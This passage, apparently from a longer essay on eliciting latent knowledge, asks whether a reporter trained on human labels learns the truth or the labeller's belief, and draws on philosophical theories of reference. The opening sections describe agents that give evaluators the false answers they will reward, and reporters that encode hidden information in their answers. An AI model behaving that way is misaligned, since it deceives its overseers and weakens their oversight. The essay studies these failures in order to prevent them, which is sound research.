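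This test differs from the one based on mutual information. Suppose the agent knows that a thief has taken the diamond and left a picture in front of the lens. If the picture fools labellers 80% of the time, the answer most likely to earn the reward is a false "yes". If it fools them 20% of the time, and the agent cannot tell in advance which labellers it will fool, the best answer is "no". Knowing that a picture makes a mistaken label more likely would still save some bits in predicting the labels. This kind of reward can therefore favour honest answers despite some regular errors, although the same errors would favour the belief if the score were mutual information.

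The conclusion of Theorem 5.1 also depends on the range of situations in which the agent is capable. The proof shows that the agent answers dishonestly in the training situations where the evaluator is predictably wrong. To conclude that the agent simulates the evaluator everywhere, one has to assume that it keeps maximising the evaluator's reward under every change in the environment, as the general definition of robust capability requires. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answers don't affect anything else that its reward depends on.

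Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every training example right, but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. An AI that aims at the truth and an AI that aims at the engineer's verdict both do as well as possible in training. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. In Theorem 5.2, which covers perfect feedback, they prove that a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator if it is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training situations, and if the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside them.

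If the labels contain learnable mistakes, any robustly capable agent must be the simulator, whereas with perfect feedback the simulator is only a possible outcome. Theorem 5.2 doesn't give the probability of that outcome, and its conclusion follows largely from the assumption that the training strategy is indifferent, meaning that it may produce any capable agent, including the simulator. A penalty that reliably favoured the direct translator would break this assumption, and the theorem would not apply. The abstract's claim that no feedback-based strategy relying only on behaviour produces an honest agent "with certainty" is compatible with a training method that nearly always produces one. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training does so.

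Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the environment, and that every question names one of them unambiguously. Translating between identical sets of variables would be trivial, so their theorems don't bear on whether translation is longer or slower than simulation. But the assumption also makes the result stronger, because the agent can still learn to answer with the evaluator's guess about sunshine even when the word "sunshine" already refers to sunshine. To make a reporter honest, training must therefore get it to use the right referent for a word in its answers, as well as find that referent.

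*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to make the strategy less neutral between fact and belief. Developers train a language model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it which quality applies, and at deployment ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would accept. The Alignment Research Center had earlier considered similar proposals. Suppose H(1), H(2) and so on are increasingly careful evaluators whose judgements eventually become correct, and training covers them up to H(N). The model might learn to imitate some later evaluator that can still be fooled. Stating the number n with each example makes it harder for the model to use one evaluator's answers for every example. But the model may then learn how the developers' labelling process behaves for each n, and it may treat a number that this process could never have produced as an accident.

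### Reporters that follow neither the fact nor the belief

Christiano and colleagues considered letting the person who operates the vault supply the labels, which adds the operator's belief as a candidate alongside the diamond and the belief of an ordinary labeller. The operator tries to fool an observer. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label records the tampering, so a reporter that copies the observer mislabels the scene.

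However, a reporter could use only human concepts and still make the best possible inference from the footage and the actions. It would check all hundred weaknesses and find that the operator had used number 9. It might miss tampering that the predictor had failed to recognise, but the direct translator would miss that too, so these scenes don't favour the translator. The two reporters give different answers when the vault's AI uses something that no human concept covers. The paper's example is a fact about transistors that lets the AI corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The direct translator reports this tampering, while the best-inference reporter reports nothing wrong.

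This reporter no longer repeats ordinary human oversights, but it still depends on the footage and on human ideas about what could have produced that footage. It reports what a tireless person with the same concepts would conclude, which is not quite B. Possibly no one ever formed that belief, so it need not have caused any of the labels. A rule that accepts only actual causes of the labels might exclude this variable, but fit to the labels can't, because the best-inference reporter gives the right answer in every training scene where the translator does.

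A sampling reporter fails in a different way. The Alignment Research Center describes it in reply to proposals that rewarded reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. The human simulator gives the same answers about any two scenes with identical footage, even if a thief has put a picture in front of the lens in only one of them, so these proposals favor a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

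The sampling reporter passes this test by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who watched the footage would assign 98% probability to the diamond being there, 1% to the camera showing a picture, and 1% to the diamond being a glass copy. The reporter uses arbitrary details of the predictor's state to draw one of these possibilities with those probabilities, then answers every question as if it were true. In training scenes where people are certain, every draw gives the correct label. In uncertain scenes, the answers vary with the predictor's state and form a consistent, plausible account, but which account the reporter gives does not depend on whether a theft occurred.

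Many contest entries tried to close this gap by rewarding answers that help a second AI, for instance to work out the predictor's internal state. The reporter can then choose the details of its answers to encode that state. In the Alignment Research Center's simplest example, it could use its answers about what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which the footage doesn't constrain. Developers could avoid questions so plainly unrelated to the vault, but the footage may also leave open whether anybody has tampered with the camera, and the reporter could use that answer as part of the code.

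## The same difficulty in theories of mental content

When someone sees a dog and comes to believe that a dog is there, the belief comes from a causal chain much like the one that produces a label. Light from the dog forms a pattern on the retina, the pattern makes neurons in the visual system fire, and the firing leads to the belief. A philosopher who says the belief is about the dog because the dog caused it has to explain why it isn't about the retinal pattern, which caused it more directly. This is the distality problem. *Disjunction and distality* (Roche and Sober, 2019) traces it back at least to David Armstrong's work in 1968 and Fred Dretske's in 1981.

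The problem also arises for causal theories of mental content, which hold that a thought is about whatever causes thoughts of its type. Kripke and Putnam could rule out unwanted causes by appealing to a speaker's intentions, but these theories can't, because intentions are mental states whose content also has to be explained. The rule for a reporter doesn't use intentions either.

Dretske noticed that a fly can cause many different retinal states in a frog, each of which may trigger the same neural state. The neural state then indicates that a fly is present without indicating which retinal state has occurred. But as Roche and Sober point out in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, it does indicate that one of those retinal states has occurred. Dretske saw this and added a condition, and in later work he appealed to the neural state's function instead. For labels, the frog's retinal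 states correspond to the many kinds of footage that can show a diamond. Dretske's observation may be a reason to prefer the fact F to the observation O, but not to the belief B, because all those kinds of footage produce the same belief.

A causal theory must also allow for false beliefs. Suppose foxes seen from far away sometimes cause the same belief as dogs do. If the belief is about whatever causes it, it seems to be about dogs-or-distant-foxes, and a person who mistook a fox for a dog would have believed something true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In the vault, "yes" could similarly come to mean "there is a diamond or a convincing picture of one". The picture is an alternative cause to the diamond, whereas the labeller's belief is one of the diamond's effects, so a theory might exclude one of these unwanted meanings and still allow the other.

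### Eight theories and 240 hybrids

Roche and Sober study purely probabilistic causal theories, which determine what a mental state is about using only a list of its possible causes and the probabilities that connect them. Their results carry over to labels if we replace the mental state with the labeller's answer, the retinal pattern with the labeller's belief, and the dog with the fact. A means that the labeller answers "yes", B that the labeller believes the diamond is there, and F that it is there. X is any candidate for what the answer is about.

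They consider four types of theory, each in two versions, one using the probability of the cause given the answer and the other using the probability of the answer given the cause. A maximum-probability theory, which is roughly what Dretske proposed in 1981, requires one to make the other certain. An increase-in-probability theory requires only that one makes the other more likely. A highest-probability theory picks the candidate with the highest conditional probability. A highest-degree-of-confirmation theory picks the candidate for which the probability rises most from its starting point.

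Roche and Sober set a low bar, on which a theory can handle a problem if it selects the intended meaning and rejects the rivals on at least one assignment of probabilities. For the distality problem, the probabilities must fit a causal chain, in which each cause raises the probability of everything after it and each link screens off the ones before it from the ones after it. For the disjunction problem, the two alternatives must never occur together, and the mental state must sometimes occur with each of them.

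| Type of theory | The answer A is about X when | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | A makes X certain | fails | fails |
| Maximum probability | X makes A certain | can handle | fails |
| Increase in probability | A makes X more likely | can handle | fails |
| Highest probability | X is the most probable candidate, given A | fails | can handle |
| Highest probability | A is more probable given X than given any rival | can handle | fails |
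| Highest degree of confirmation | A raises the probability of X more than that of any rival | can handle | fails |
| Highest degree of confirmation | X raises the probability of A more than any rival does | can handle | fails |

The table has only seven rows because the two increase-in-probability theories are equivalent. If A makes X more likely, then X makes A more likely. The theory in the last row also duplicates another, although Roche and Sober count the two separately. It ranks candidates by P(A|X) − P(A), which gives the same ranking as P(A|X) alone because P(A) is the same for every candidate.

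None of the theories can solve both problems. The 240 hybrids each combine two or more of the theories. Half require X to meet every condition, and half require it to meet at least one. Requiring every condition excludes F if F fails any of them, while requiring only one allows B if B meets any of them. The only condition that can favour F over B is being the most probable candidate given A, and any hybrid that includes it fails to solve the disjunction problem. Roche and Sober also tried treating each condition as only necessary for meaning, or only sufficient, and again no theory passed both tests.

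### Why the nearer cause wins

An identity that Roche and Sober take from earlier work by Tomoji Shogenji explains most of the failures in the last column. Because B screens off F from A, the diamond affects the chance of a "yes" only by changing the chance of the belief:

P(A|F) = P(A|B) P(B|F) + P(A|not B) [1 − P(B|F)]

Over all scenes, the chance of a "yes" is

P(A) = P(A|B) P(B) + P(A|not B) [1 − P(B)]

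Subtracting the second line from the first gives

P(A|F) − P(A) = [P(B|F) − P(B)] [P(A|B) − P(A|not B)]

We can also rearrange the second line to get

P(A|B) − P(A) = [1 − P(B)] [P(A|B) − P(A|not B)]

If we solve this for the last bracket and substitute, the result is

P(A|F) − P(A) = [P(B|F) − P(B)] [P(A|B) − P(A)] / [1 − P(B)]

The left side is how much the fact raises the probability of a "yes". On the right, P(A|B) − P(A) is how much the belief raises it, and the remaining terms form the fraction [P(B|F) − P(B)] / [1 − P(B)]. This fraction is below 1 whenever P(B|F) is below 1, which is the case if the labeller ever fails to recognise a diamond that is there. The fact then raises the probability of a "yes" by less than the belief does.

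The thousand scenes from earlier provide a check. The labeller believed the diamond was there in 98% of the scenes where it was, and in 54% of all scenes. The probability of a "yes" was 0.99 given the belief and 0.5392 overall. The right side is therefore 0.44 × 0.4508 / 0.46, which is 0.4312. The probability of a "yes" given the diamond was 0.9704, and subtracting 0.5392 also gives 0.4312. The diamond's presence therefore raises the probability of a "yes" by about 96% as much as the belief does.

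The fact F scores lower than the belief B in this comparison because the labeller missed ten diamonds. If the labeller had recognised every diamond and still been fooled in 50 other scenes, P(A|F) and P(A|B) would have been equal. A theory that needs a single winner still could not have selected F, because F would have tied with B. Mutual information would still have favoured B.

A similar calculation works from the answer back to its causes:

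P(F|A) − P(F) = [P(B|A) − P(B)] [P(F|B) − P(F|not B)]

The last bracket can't exceed 1, and it is below 1 if labellers make mistakes. Learning that the answer was "yes" therefore raises the probability of the fact less than that of the belief. In the thousand scenes, the probability of the fact rises by 40 percentage points and that of the belief by 45.

### When the most probable cause is the distant one

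The exception in the table is the theory that selects the candidate that is most probable given the answer. This theory selects F over B when P(F|A) is higher than P(B|A). Some labellers type "yes" by accident when the diamond is there but they don't believe it is, and these answers count only for F. Others type "yes" because they falsely believe the diamond is there, which counts only for B. P(F|A) is higher exactly when answers of the first kind outnumber answers of the second.

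We can restate an example from Roche and Sober as another thousand scenes. The diamond is present in about 252, and the labeller believes it is there in 151 of those and in no others. A labeller who has the belief almost always types "yes", while one who lacks it still types "yes" about 10% of the time. This produces about 237 "yes" answers. The diamond is present for 160 of them, or 68%, and the labeller has the belief for 150, or 63%. The percentage is higher for F, the diamond's presence, because in ten of the scenes with a diamond the labeller typed "yes" by mistake, without believing it was there.

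The result also depends on base rates, meaning how common each cause is in general. In the original thousand scenes, half of which contained a diamond, P(F|A) was 90% and P(B|A) was 99%, so this theory selected the belief. If the labeller's rates of missed diamonds, false alarms and slips stayed the same and only the frequency of diamonds changed, the theory would select the fact once there were more than 495 scenes with a diamond for every scene without one. The theory would then give the labeller's "yes" a different meaning, even though the labeller was the same.

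Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, describe a similar difficulty using an example of mimicry. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. Suppose each kind of insect triggers the predator's "bee" state 60% of the time, and 60% of the insects are droneflies and 40% are bees. A dronefly is then the more probable cause of the state. It would be odd to conclude that the predator is thinking of droneflies, since predators have no reason to avoid harmless food. Artiga and Sebastián object that if a mental state were about its most probable cause, one could change what it is about "by simply killing some bees".

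The theory that can select F then can't solve the disjunction problem, whatever the probabilities are. A diamond can't be more probable than a diamond-or-picture, since every scene that contains a diamond also contains a diamond or a picture. Suppose that pictures caused all 50 of the labeller's false alarms in the original thousand scenes and appeared nowhere else. A diamond is present for 90% of the "yes" answers, but a diamond or a picture is present for 99%. Under the theory, "yes" would therefore mean that a diamond or a picture is present, and the labeller's "yes" to a picture would be true.

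### Correlation, mutual information and a squared score

Philosophers sometimes call a high conditional probability a correlation. Roche and Sober ask whether correlation in the statistician's sense would do better. The statistical measure can handle the disjunction problem, but not the distality problem. For yes-or-no variables on a causal chain, this is because the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way, so an extra link can only weaken it. In the original thousand scenes, the fact has a correlation of 0.88 with the belief, and the belief has a correlation of 0.98 with the answer. The fact's correlation with the answer is the product of the two, about 0.87.

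They also build a theory from mutual information. It first finds the set of alternatives, such as "diamond present" and "diamond absent", that shares the most information with the answer. It then selects the member of that set that best fits a "yes". The theory also fails on distality, because of the data processing inequality.

Changing the measure of confirmation rarely helps. A "yes" is more probable given the belief (99%) than given the fact (97%), and less probable without the belief (1%) than without the fact (11%). Roche and Sober show that if a measure ranks one candidate above another whenever both of these comparisons favour it, a theory that selects the candidate best confirmed by the answer will select the belief.

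They did find a measure that breaks this pattern and passes both of their tests. It scores each candidate by

P(X|A)² − P(X)²

The measure factors into [P(X|A) − P(X)] [P(X|A) + P(X)]. The first bracket is the ordinary rise in probability, which is larger for the nearer cause. The second is larger for causes that are common to begin with. In the example with 252 diamonds, the belief has the larger rise, 0.48 against 0.42, but the diamond is more common and has the larger sum, 0.93 against 0.78. The products are 0.39 for the diamond and 0.38 for the belief, so the diamond scores slightly higher. In the original thousand scenes, the belief scores higher, 0.69 against 0.56.

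Roche and Sober don't recommend this measure, and ask why anyone should square the probabilities instead of cubing them. It also fails a stronger version of the disjunction problem, in which both alternatives make the mental state more likely. The original version allowed an example where one alternative made it less likely, which is not how foxes lead people to think of dogs. If X and Y can't both occur, the score for "X or Y" is the sum of their separate scores plus

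2 [P(X|A) P(Y|A) − P(X) P(Y)]

When X and Y each make A more likely, A makes each of them more likely too, so this extra term is positive. The two separate scores are positive as well, so "X or Y" must score higher than X. The ordinary rise P(X|A) − P(X) also favors "X or Y", because the rises for two exclusive alternatives add up.

In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober ask a different question, which is how a scientist could have evidence that a frog's neural state is about flies. They score each causal model by how well it should predict new data, using the Akaike Information Criterion:

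score = ln P(data | fitted model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the model. One model treats flies as the cause of the neural state and has one parameter. Another treats ten different retinal states as causes and has one parameter for each. If the data have a probability of 1/10 under the fly model and 9/10 under the retinal model, the scores are −3.3 and −10.1. The fly model, which uses the more distant cause, scores higher although it fits the data worse.

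This advantage depends on the choice of retinal model and the amount of data. In a footnote they consider a retinal model in which all ten states share one parameter, and it scores −1.1, better than the fly model. A labeller's belief resembles this simpler model, since it combines the many kinds of footage into a single yes or no. Enough data can also outweigh the penalty, just as enough labels can outweigh the added length of describing the labeller. After five such batches of data, the retinal model with ten parameters would score −10.5 and the fly model −12.5.

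### Attempts to exclude nearer causes

Some theories that rely on statistical dependence are meant to explain what neuroscientists do when they say that a group of neurons represents something. The difficulty arises for the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Artiga and Sebastián suppose that a network there fires strongly when a face is in view, and that a face is the thing most likely to be present when it fires. But neurons in the thalamus are also active whenever a face is in view, and the network's firing will normally depend more closely on their activity than on the face. These theories then imply that the network represents activity in the thalamus. Even if we exclude brain states, they might still imply that the network represents "face-looking things" instead of faces.

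In Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. His measure compares single events, so for a given answer A it ranks each candidate X by P(A|X), the probability of the answer given that candidate. Artiga and Sebastián read him as adding a second condition, which compares representations with each other. Under this condition, neurons that respond to all mammals don't represent dogs, because a dog is less likely when they fire than when more specialised neurons do. The condition doesn't decide between a dog and the retinal pattern it causes. Usher's *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004) describes the candidates as kinds of item in the environment, which would exclude the retinal pattern and activity in the thalamus. This wouldn't help a reporter, because a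 labeller's belief is as much a part of an AI's environment as the diamond is.

Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory applies only to terms for natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a mental term that occurs in four of a person's six encounters with one kind of thing, all three encounters with a second kind, and one of four encounters with a third. The term refers to the second kind, which causes it most efficiently, meaning in the largest share of encounters, even though the first kind has caused it more often. Dogs can't cause a term more efficiently than the retinal patterns through which they act, so under this theory the term can refer to dogs only if those patterns aren't a natural kind.

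Artiga and Sebastián reply that the restriction excludes either too little or too much. If photons and states of early vision count as natural kinds, they remain better candidates than faces. If they don't count, no thought could refer to them, yet people do think about them. A rule that never let a reporter's words refer to beliefs would have a similar problem, since some questions are about what people believe.

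Eliasmith acknowledges the difficulty in *How Neurons Mean* (2000). He starts from the idea that a neural state refers to whatever it depends on most, provided that energy passes between the two. If two people look at the same cat, each person's brain state might depend more on the other's than on the cat, but the energy requirement rules out the other person's brain state as the referent because no energy passes between their brains. However, the requirement doesn't rule out earlier states in the same brain, and Eliasmith says that without a further condition the result would be "a kind of solipsism".

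Eliasmith therefore adds that a neural state cannot refer to something if the brain's own computation connects the two. When a person reaches for a pen, one circuit predicts the signals that the arm will send back. The circuit's activity depends most closely on those signals, but a computation connects the two, so the circuit refers to the arm's position instead. A neural state can still refer to a brain state in unusual cases, such as when someone watches a live scan of their own brain and thinks about a state they see on it.

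Artiga and Sebastián object that if computation is an operation on representations, as many people define it, we have to know what the brain's states represent before we can apply the condition. They also point out that the condition doesn't exclude nearer causes outside the brain, such as photons and face-looking things. For labels, the condition would exclude B only if the labeller's reasoning counted as part of the system's own computation. Even then, O would remain, because the footage is outside the labeller's head, and a "yes" could still mean "the footage looks as if there is a diamond".

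Sometimes the nearer cause is the right answer, since people think about their own perceptions as well as about dogs and faces. Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that a theory based only on statistical dependence can't distinguish the two kinds of thought. Suppose labellers answer two questions about every scene, "Is the diamond in the vault?" and "Do you believe that the diamond is in the vault?" Barring slips, an honest labeller would always give the same answer to both. Both answers would then have the same probabilistic relations to F and B, so a theory that uses nothing else has to give them the same meaning and will be wrong about one of them.

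### Asymmetric dependence

In 1987, Jerry Fodor proposed a test that looks at which causal links depend on which others, instead of comparing probabilities. Foxes can make a person think of dogs, but only because dogs can. If dogs no longer had this effect, foxes wouldn't either, whereas a person could learn to recognise foxes and still think of dogs on seeing dogs. So the link from foxes depends on the link from dogs, but not the reverse. On Fodor's theory, a mental state is about the cause whose link all the others depend on in this one-sided way. The dependence has to hold at a single time. Otherwise, when a dog learns to salivate at a bell because the bell used to come with food, its salivation would count as being about food.

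The test handles imperfect fakes well. Labellers say "yes" to such a picture of a diamond only because they say "yes" to diamonds, and they could learn to spot the picture without changing how they respond to diamonds. The test has more trouble with perfect fakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called "jade". If either mineral could no longer make people think of jade, the other couldn't either, so neither link is more basic. The same would hold for a diamond and a picture that produced exactly the same footage.

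Philosophers also object that the test seems to rely on meaning. Foxes make people think of dogs only because dogs do, and the obvious explanation is that the thought already means "dog". This is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain where meaning comes from. It matters less for a reporter, because its developers can assume that labellers mean something by their answers.

Fodor discussed whether the test would pick out a cause nearer than the dog, such as the pattern on the retina. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs always produce the same retinal pattern. If that pattern no longer made people think of dogs, then dogs wouldn't either. But if dogs came to look different, the old pattern would still make people think of dogs, even though dogs no longer did. The link from dogs depends on the link from the pattern, so by this test the thought is about the pattern. Dogs actually produce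 many patterns and sounds. If one of these stopped making people think of dogs, the rest would keep the link from dogs going. If dogs stopped producing any of them, dogs would no longer make people think of dogs, but each pattern and sound still would. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there is then no link on which all the others depend, so the test assigns no meaning at all.

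Labels are closer to the unrealistic case. The footage varies, but it affects the answer through a single belief. If labellers stopped typing what they believe, a diamond in the vault would no longer lead to a "yes". If somebody unplugged the camera, the diamond would have no effect, but a labeller who believed it was there would still type "yes". The diamond's link to the answer depends on the belief's link, but not vice versa, so asymmetric dependence selects B over F. It also selects the keystroke over the belief. If the keyboard broke, a labeller's belief that the diamond is there would no longer produce a "yes", but the signal that the key normally sends still would.

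## Whether a causal theory of reference has to pick the best predictor

A causal theory of reference arrives at the labeller's belief by a short argument:

1. A term refers to whatever best explains people's use of it.
2. Whatever best predicts people's use of a term best explains it.
3. The labeller's belief (B) best predicts when the labeller will say that the diamond is in the vault.
4. Therefore, when labellers say that the diamond is in the vault, their words refer to B.

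We can call this the collapse argument, because it collapses the difference between what people talk about and what they believe about it. If its conclusion were right, a labeller who mistook a picture for the diamond would have said something true.

Premise 3 follows from the data processing inequality, with the qualifications about keystrokes and unpredictable mistakes, so avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting premise 1 or premise 2. Rejecting either one would show only that the theory need not return B. Showing that it returns the fact, F, would take a further argument.

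Premise 2 is false in general. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. This example doesn't count against B, because the belief, unlike the barometer, causes what it predicts. A medical example is more useful to a defender of F. Untreated syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, a late disorder of the brain, although most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. If a cause can explain an effect it predicts badly, F might explain the answers better than B, even though B predicts them better.

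Whether a causal theory of reference has to pick the best predictor depends on what makes one explanation better than another. We can test several accounts of this on the case where a robber covers the camera lens with a picture of the diamond and takes the real one, so that the labeller types "yes".

### Causes that fit their effects

*Proportionality* (2021) describes an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any shade of red.

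In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo turns this into a condition on causes. He says that x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. This definition is about what would have happened, unlike the earlier one, which used probabilities. A cause must screen off anything it is part of, and none of its parts may screen it off. "Part" is meant in a logical sense, in which being red is part of being scarlet because a scarlet thing is red and something more.

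In the covered-lens scene, the condition favours "the footage shows a diamond" over "the footage shows a printed diamond", since the labeller would have typed "yes" to either. But it doesn't rank the footage above the belief or the reverse, because neither is part of the other. The diamond's presence can't be the cause, because the diamond is gone. Its absence didn't cause the "yes" either, since the labeller would have given the same answer if the robber had hung the picture and left the diamond alone. Yablo's condition therefore selects O or B as the cause of this label, but not F. In an undisturbed scene, it allows both F and B as causes.

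A stronger principle, which Yablo calls superproportionality, would rank the candidates. It requires a cause to screen off every other candidate and be screened off by none. The belief would then beat the diamond, because a labeller who had the belief without the diamond would still type "yes". The keystroke would beat the belief for the same reason. Yablo finds a general version of this argument in Bertrand Russell, who reasoned that a cause acting through an intermediary is not enough for its effect, and is not required once the intermediary is present. That would leave only simultaneous causes. Russell wanted to discredit the notion of cause, but Yablo thinks the argument discredits superproportionality instead. He estimates that if each comparison between candidates were equally likely to go either way, then with four candidates, none would qualify about 94% of the time.

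Premise 2 places much the same requirement on explanations as superproportionality places on causes, since it rules out an earlier cause as soon as a later one screens it off. Yablo's argument is a good reason to reject that requirement. Without it, the diamond and the belief both remain candidates, so F isn't ruled out, but that doesn't make F the referent.

Yablo also describes causes that we can't specify without mentioning the outside world. In an example from Quine, a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto that roof. Many different brain states would count as having this desire, and an anatomist couldn't find a manageable description of what they share. Labellers' brains differ too, and the obvious thing their beliefs have in common is that they concern the diamond. But B can still be specified without F, because the human simulator defines it as the output of human inference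 on the footage, without saying what the belief is about.

### Stability and what-if questions

Stability favours B more clearly. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal claim sensitive if it would stop holding under various changes in circumstances. Suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The breakage depends on her scratch only because Billy is there and keeps his promise. A rock that hits a bottle will break it in a much wider range of circumstances.

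Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, note that when one event causes another only through an intermediary that also has other causes, the intermediary's link to the effect typically holds in more circumstances than the first event's does. For example, pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, by causing a blood clot. Smoking can also cause a clot, and the clot can lead to an embolism whichever of them caused it. In the label chain, the diamond leads to a "yes" only if the camera works, nothing covers the lens and the labeller pays attention, while the belief leads to a "yes" as long as the labeller types what they believe. In the covered-lens scene, the label still depends on the belief but not on the diamond, so choosing the more stable cause selects the belief, B.

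Blanchard and colleagues distinguish this kind of stability, which they call breadth, from guidance, in which a causal claim becomes more reliable by stating the conditions it needs. High cholesterol causes heart disease only if the cholesterol is low-density. A claim about low-density cholesterol covers the same cases of disease and excludes the harmless cases of high cholesterol. Similarly, one could say that a diamond in the vault causes a "yes" provided that nothing covers the lens. The covered-lens scene is then not an exception to the claim, but the claim doesn't explain that scene's label. A defender of B can also add conditions, such as there being no banana peel on the floor, so guidance gives F no particular advantage.

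Hitchcock and Woodward had proposed that an explanation is deeper if it answers more questions about what would have happened had things been different. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this doesn't rank the pregnancy against the clot, because each explanation answers questions that the other doesn't, about what would have happened without the pregnancy or without the clot. The same is true of F and B in ordinary scenes. In the covered-lens scene, though, only B meets their approach's more basic requirement that changing the cause would have changed the effect in the actual circumstances.

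### The right level of description

In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) proposes that, other things being equal, we should prefer explanations that show more fully what an effect depends on. He tests this on an example by the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall, in which a variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The claim that Sophie pecks at scarlet targets and not cyan ones is true, but it leaves out what she would do with a maroon or yellow target. Woodward judges it worse than a claim about red and not-red.

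Developers who label only easy scenes are in a similar position. A diamond in plain view and an empty pedestal correspond to scarlet and cyan, and a covered lens corresponds to a colour they haven't tried. When the labels contain no mistakes, F and B have equal mutual information with them. Woodward's criterion favours B, because it also covers what the labeller would have typed in scenes that never occurred, and F predicts some of those labels wrongly. Choosing the variable that best explains the labels, rather than the one that best predicts them, can therefore make F less likely to be selected.

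Much of the paper is about whether to explain something in large-scale or small-scale terms. Given the temperature of a gas, further facts about the positions of its molecules make almost no difference to its large-scale behaviour, so we can leave them out. Woodward calls such facts conditionally irrelevant. This helps with a predictor that represents what is at each point in space. Once we know whether the diamond is in the vault, its position to the nearest millimetre normally makes no difference to the label, so a single variable can replace billions. Similarly, one belief can replace the activity of many neurons. This gives us a level of description for F and another for B, but no reason to choose one over the other. If we apply the definition along the whole chain, the diamond's presence is irrelevant conditional on the belief, and we get B again.

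The best explanation also might not be a single variable. Woodward prefers models that show distinct causes separately over models that lump them together. By that standard, the whole chain F → O → B → A explains the labels better than F or B alone, since it shows how a theft, a covered lens or a change of mind would affect the answer. But the whole chain doesn't determine which variable a reporter should report.

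Woodward's criterion applies only after we have decided what to explain. The rule for a reporter explains answers, and explaining something else, such as why people's actions succeed, could change the result.

### Why "yes" here and "no" there

People often ask why one thing happened and not another. Peter Lipton proposed that we should answer by citing a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. If Jones has paresis and Smith doesn't, Jones's syphilis can explain the difference as long as Smith never had syphilis, even though the disease made paresis only slightly likely.

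This looks promising for F, because it doesn't reward a cause for predicting well. The result depends on which two labels we compare.

| Labels to explain | Fact differs | Footage differs | Belief differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to an undisturbed vault, "no" to a theft in plain view | yes | yes | yes |
| "Yes" to the covered lens, "no" to a theft in plain view | no | yes | yes |
| "Yes" to the covered lens, "no" from a colleague who noticed the edge of the picture | no | no | yes |

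In the first row, any of the three could explain the contrast. In the other two rows the diamond is missing on both sides, so its absence can't explain why the answers differ. The fact could explain a contrast without the belief only if the labeller had the same belief in two scenes but typed different answers. On the label chain this happens only through slips, which the fact doesn't explain.

In conversation, though, people tend to cite the fact. If someone asked a labeller why they said "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday, the labeller would probably reply that somebody stole the diamond on Monday night. That is a good reply because the questioner wanted to know about the diamond. A machine that used this preference to choose F from the first row would already need information about the conversation's topic.

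### What Kripke and Putnam add to causation

So we can reject premise 2, but none of these accounts of explanation gives F in the case of the covered lens. It is better to reject premise 1, because neither Kripke nor Putnam thought that something is a word's referent just because it explains the word's use.

The premise leaves out what the speaker is trying to name, as Le Verrier's discovery shows. Neptune disturbed the orbit of Uranus, the disturbance changed what astronomers saw, and they recorded their observations as figures in tables. All of these helped to cause Le Verrier's use of the name "Neptune". The figures were closer to his calculations in the causal chain than the planet was, and if they had contained the right kind of error, he might have made the same calculations with no planet there. But the name didn't refer to the figures, because he was trying to name a planet.

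Putnam's account of "water" adds a relation of sameness, so "diamond" would apply to whatever is the same mineral as the speaker's sample. In the covered-lens scene, the labeller is looking at an image of paper and ink, which are not the same mineral as any diamond. The labeller's "yes" is therefore false and the reporter should answer "no", so this account does select F.

The result depends on the choice of relation. The picture would count as a diamond if the relation were "looks the same on camera as the sample", and the term would again refer to B if it were "leads people to the same belief as the sample". A sample has all of these relations to other things, so it can't determine which one a speaker has in mind. Kripke and Putnam can leave that to the speaker, because on their view a term refers to the cause that its users meant to name, or to things of the same kind. A causal theorist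 who accepts this can reject the first step of the collapse argument.

### The qua problem

That answer assumes that a naming event can name one thing and not the others involved in it. Michael Devitt asked how it does so. When somebody looks at a new cat and names it, the light reaching them comes from the front of the cat, over a few seconds, so they are in causal contact with the cat's face and a short stage of its life as well as with the whole animal. Words for kinds raise a similar question, since the animal someone points at to teach the word "cat" is also a mammal and a pet. Devitt called this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the person must somehow name the thing as a cat and not as a face.

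*Designation* (1981) concludes that a person naming something must think of it under some general category, such as animal. If the thing turns out to be a shadow, the naming fails. The category would also exclude unwanted causes further along the chain, since an image on the retina isn't an animal and a belief about a diamond isn't a mineral.

The theory then depends partly on description, and the words or concepts in the description need referents too. If "mineral" refers to minerals because of how people came to use it, we can ask why it doesn't refer to whatever people believe to be minerals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar recurring problem in causal theories of mental content, whose attempts to separate the right causes from the wrong ones tend to rely on meaning without explaining it.

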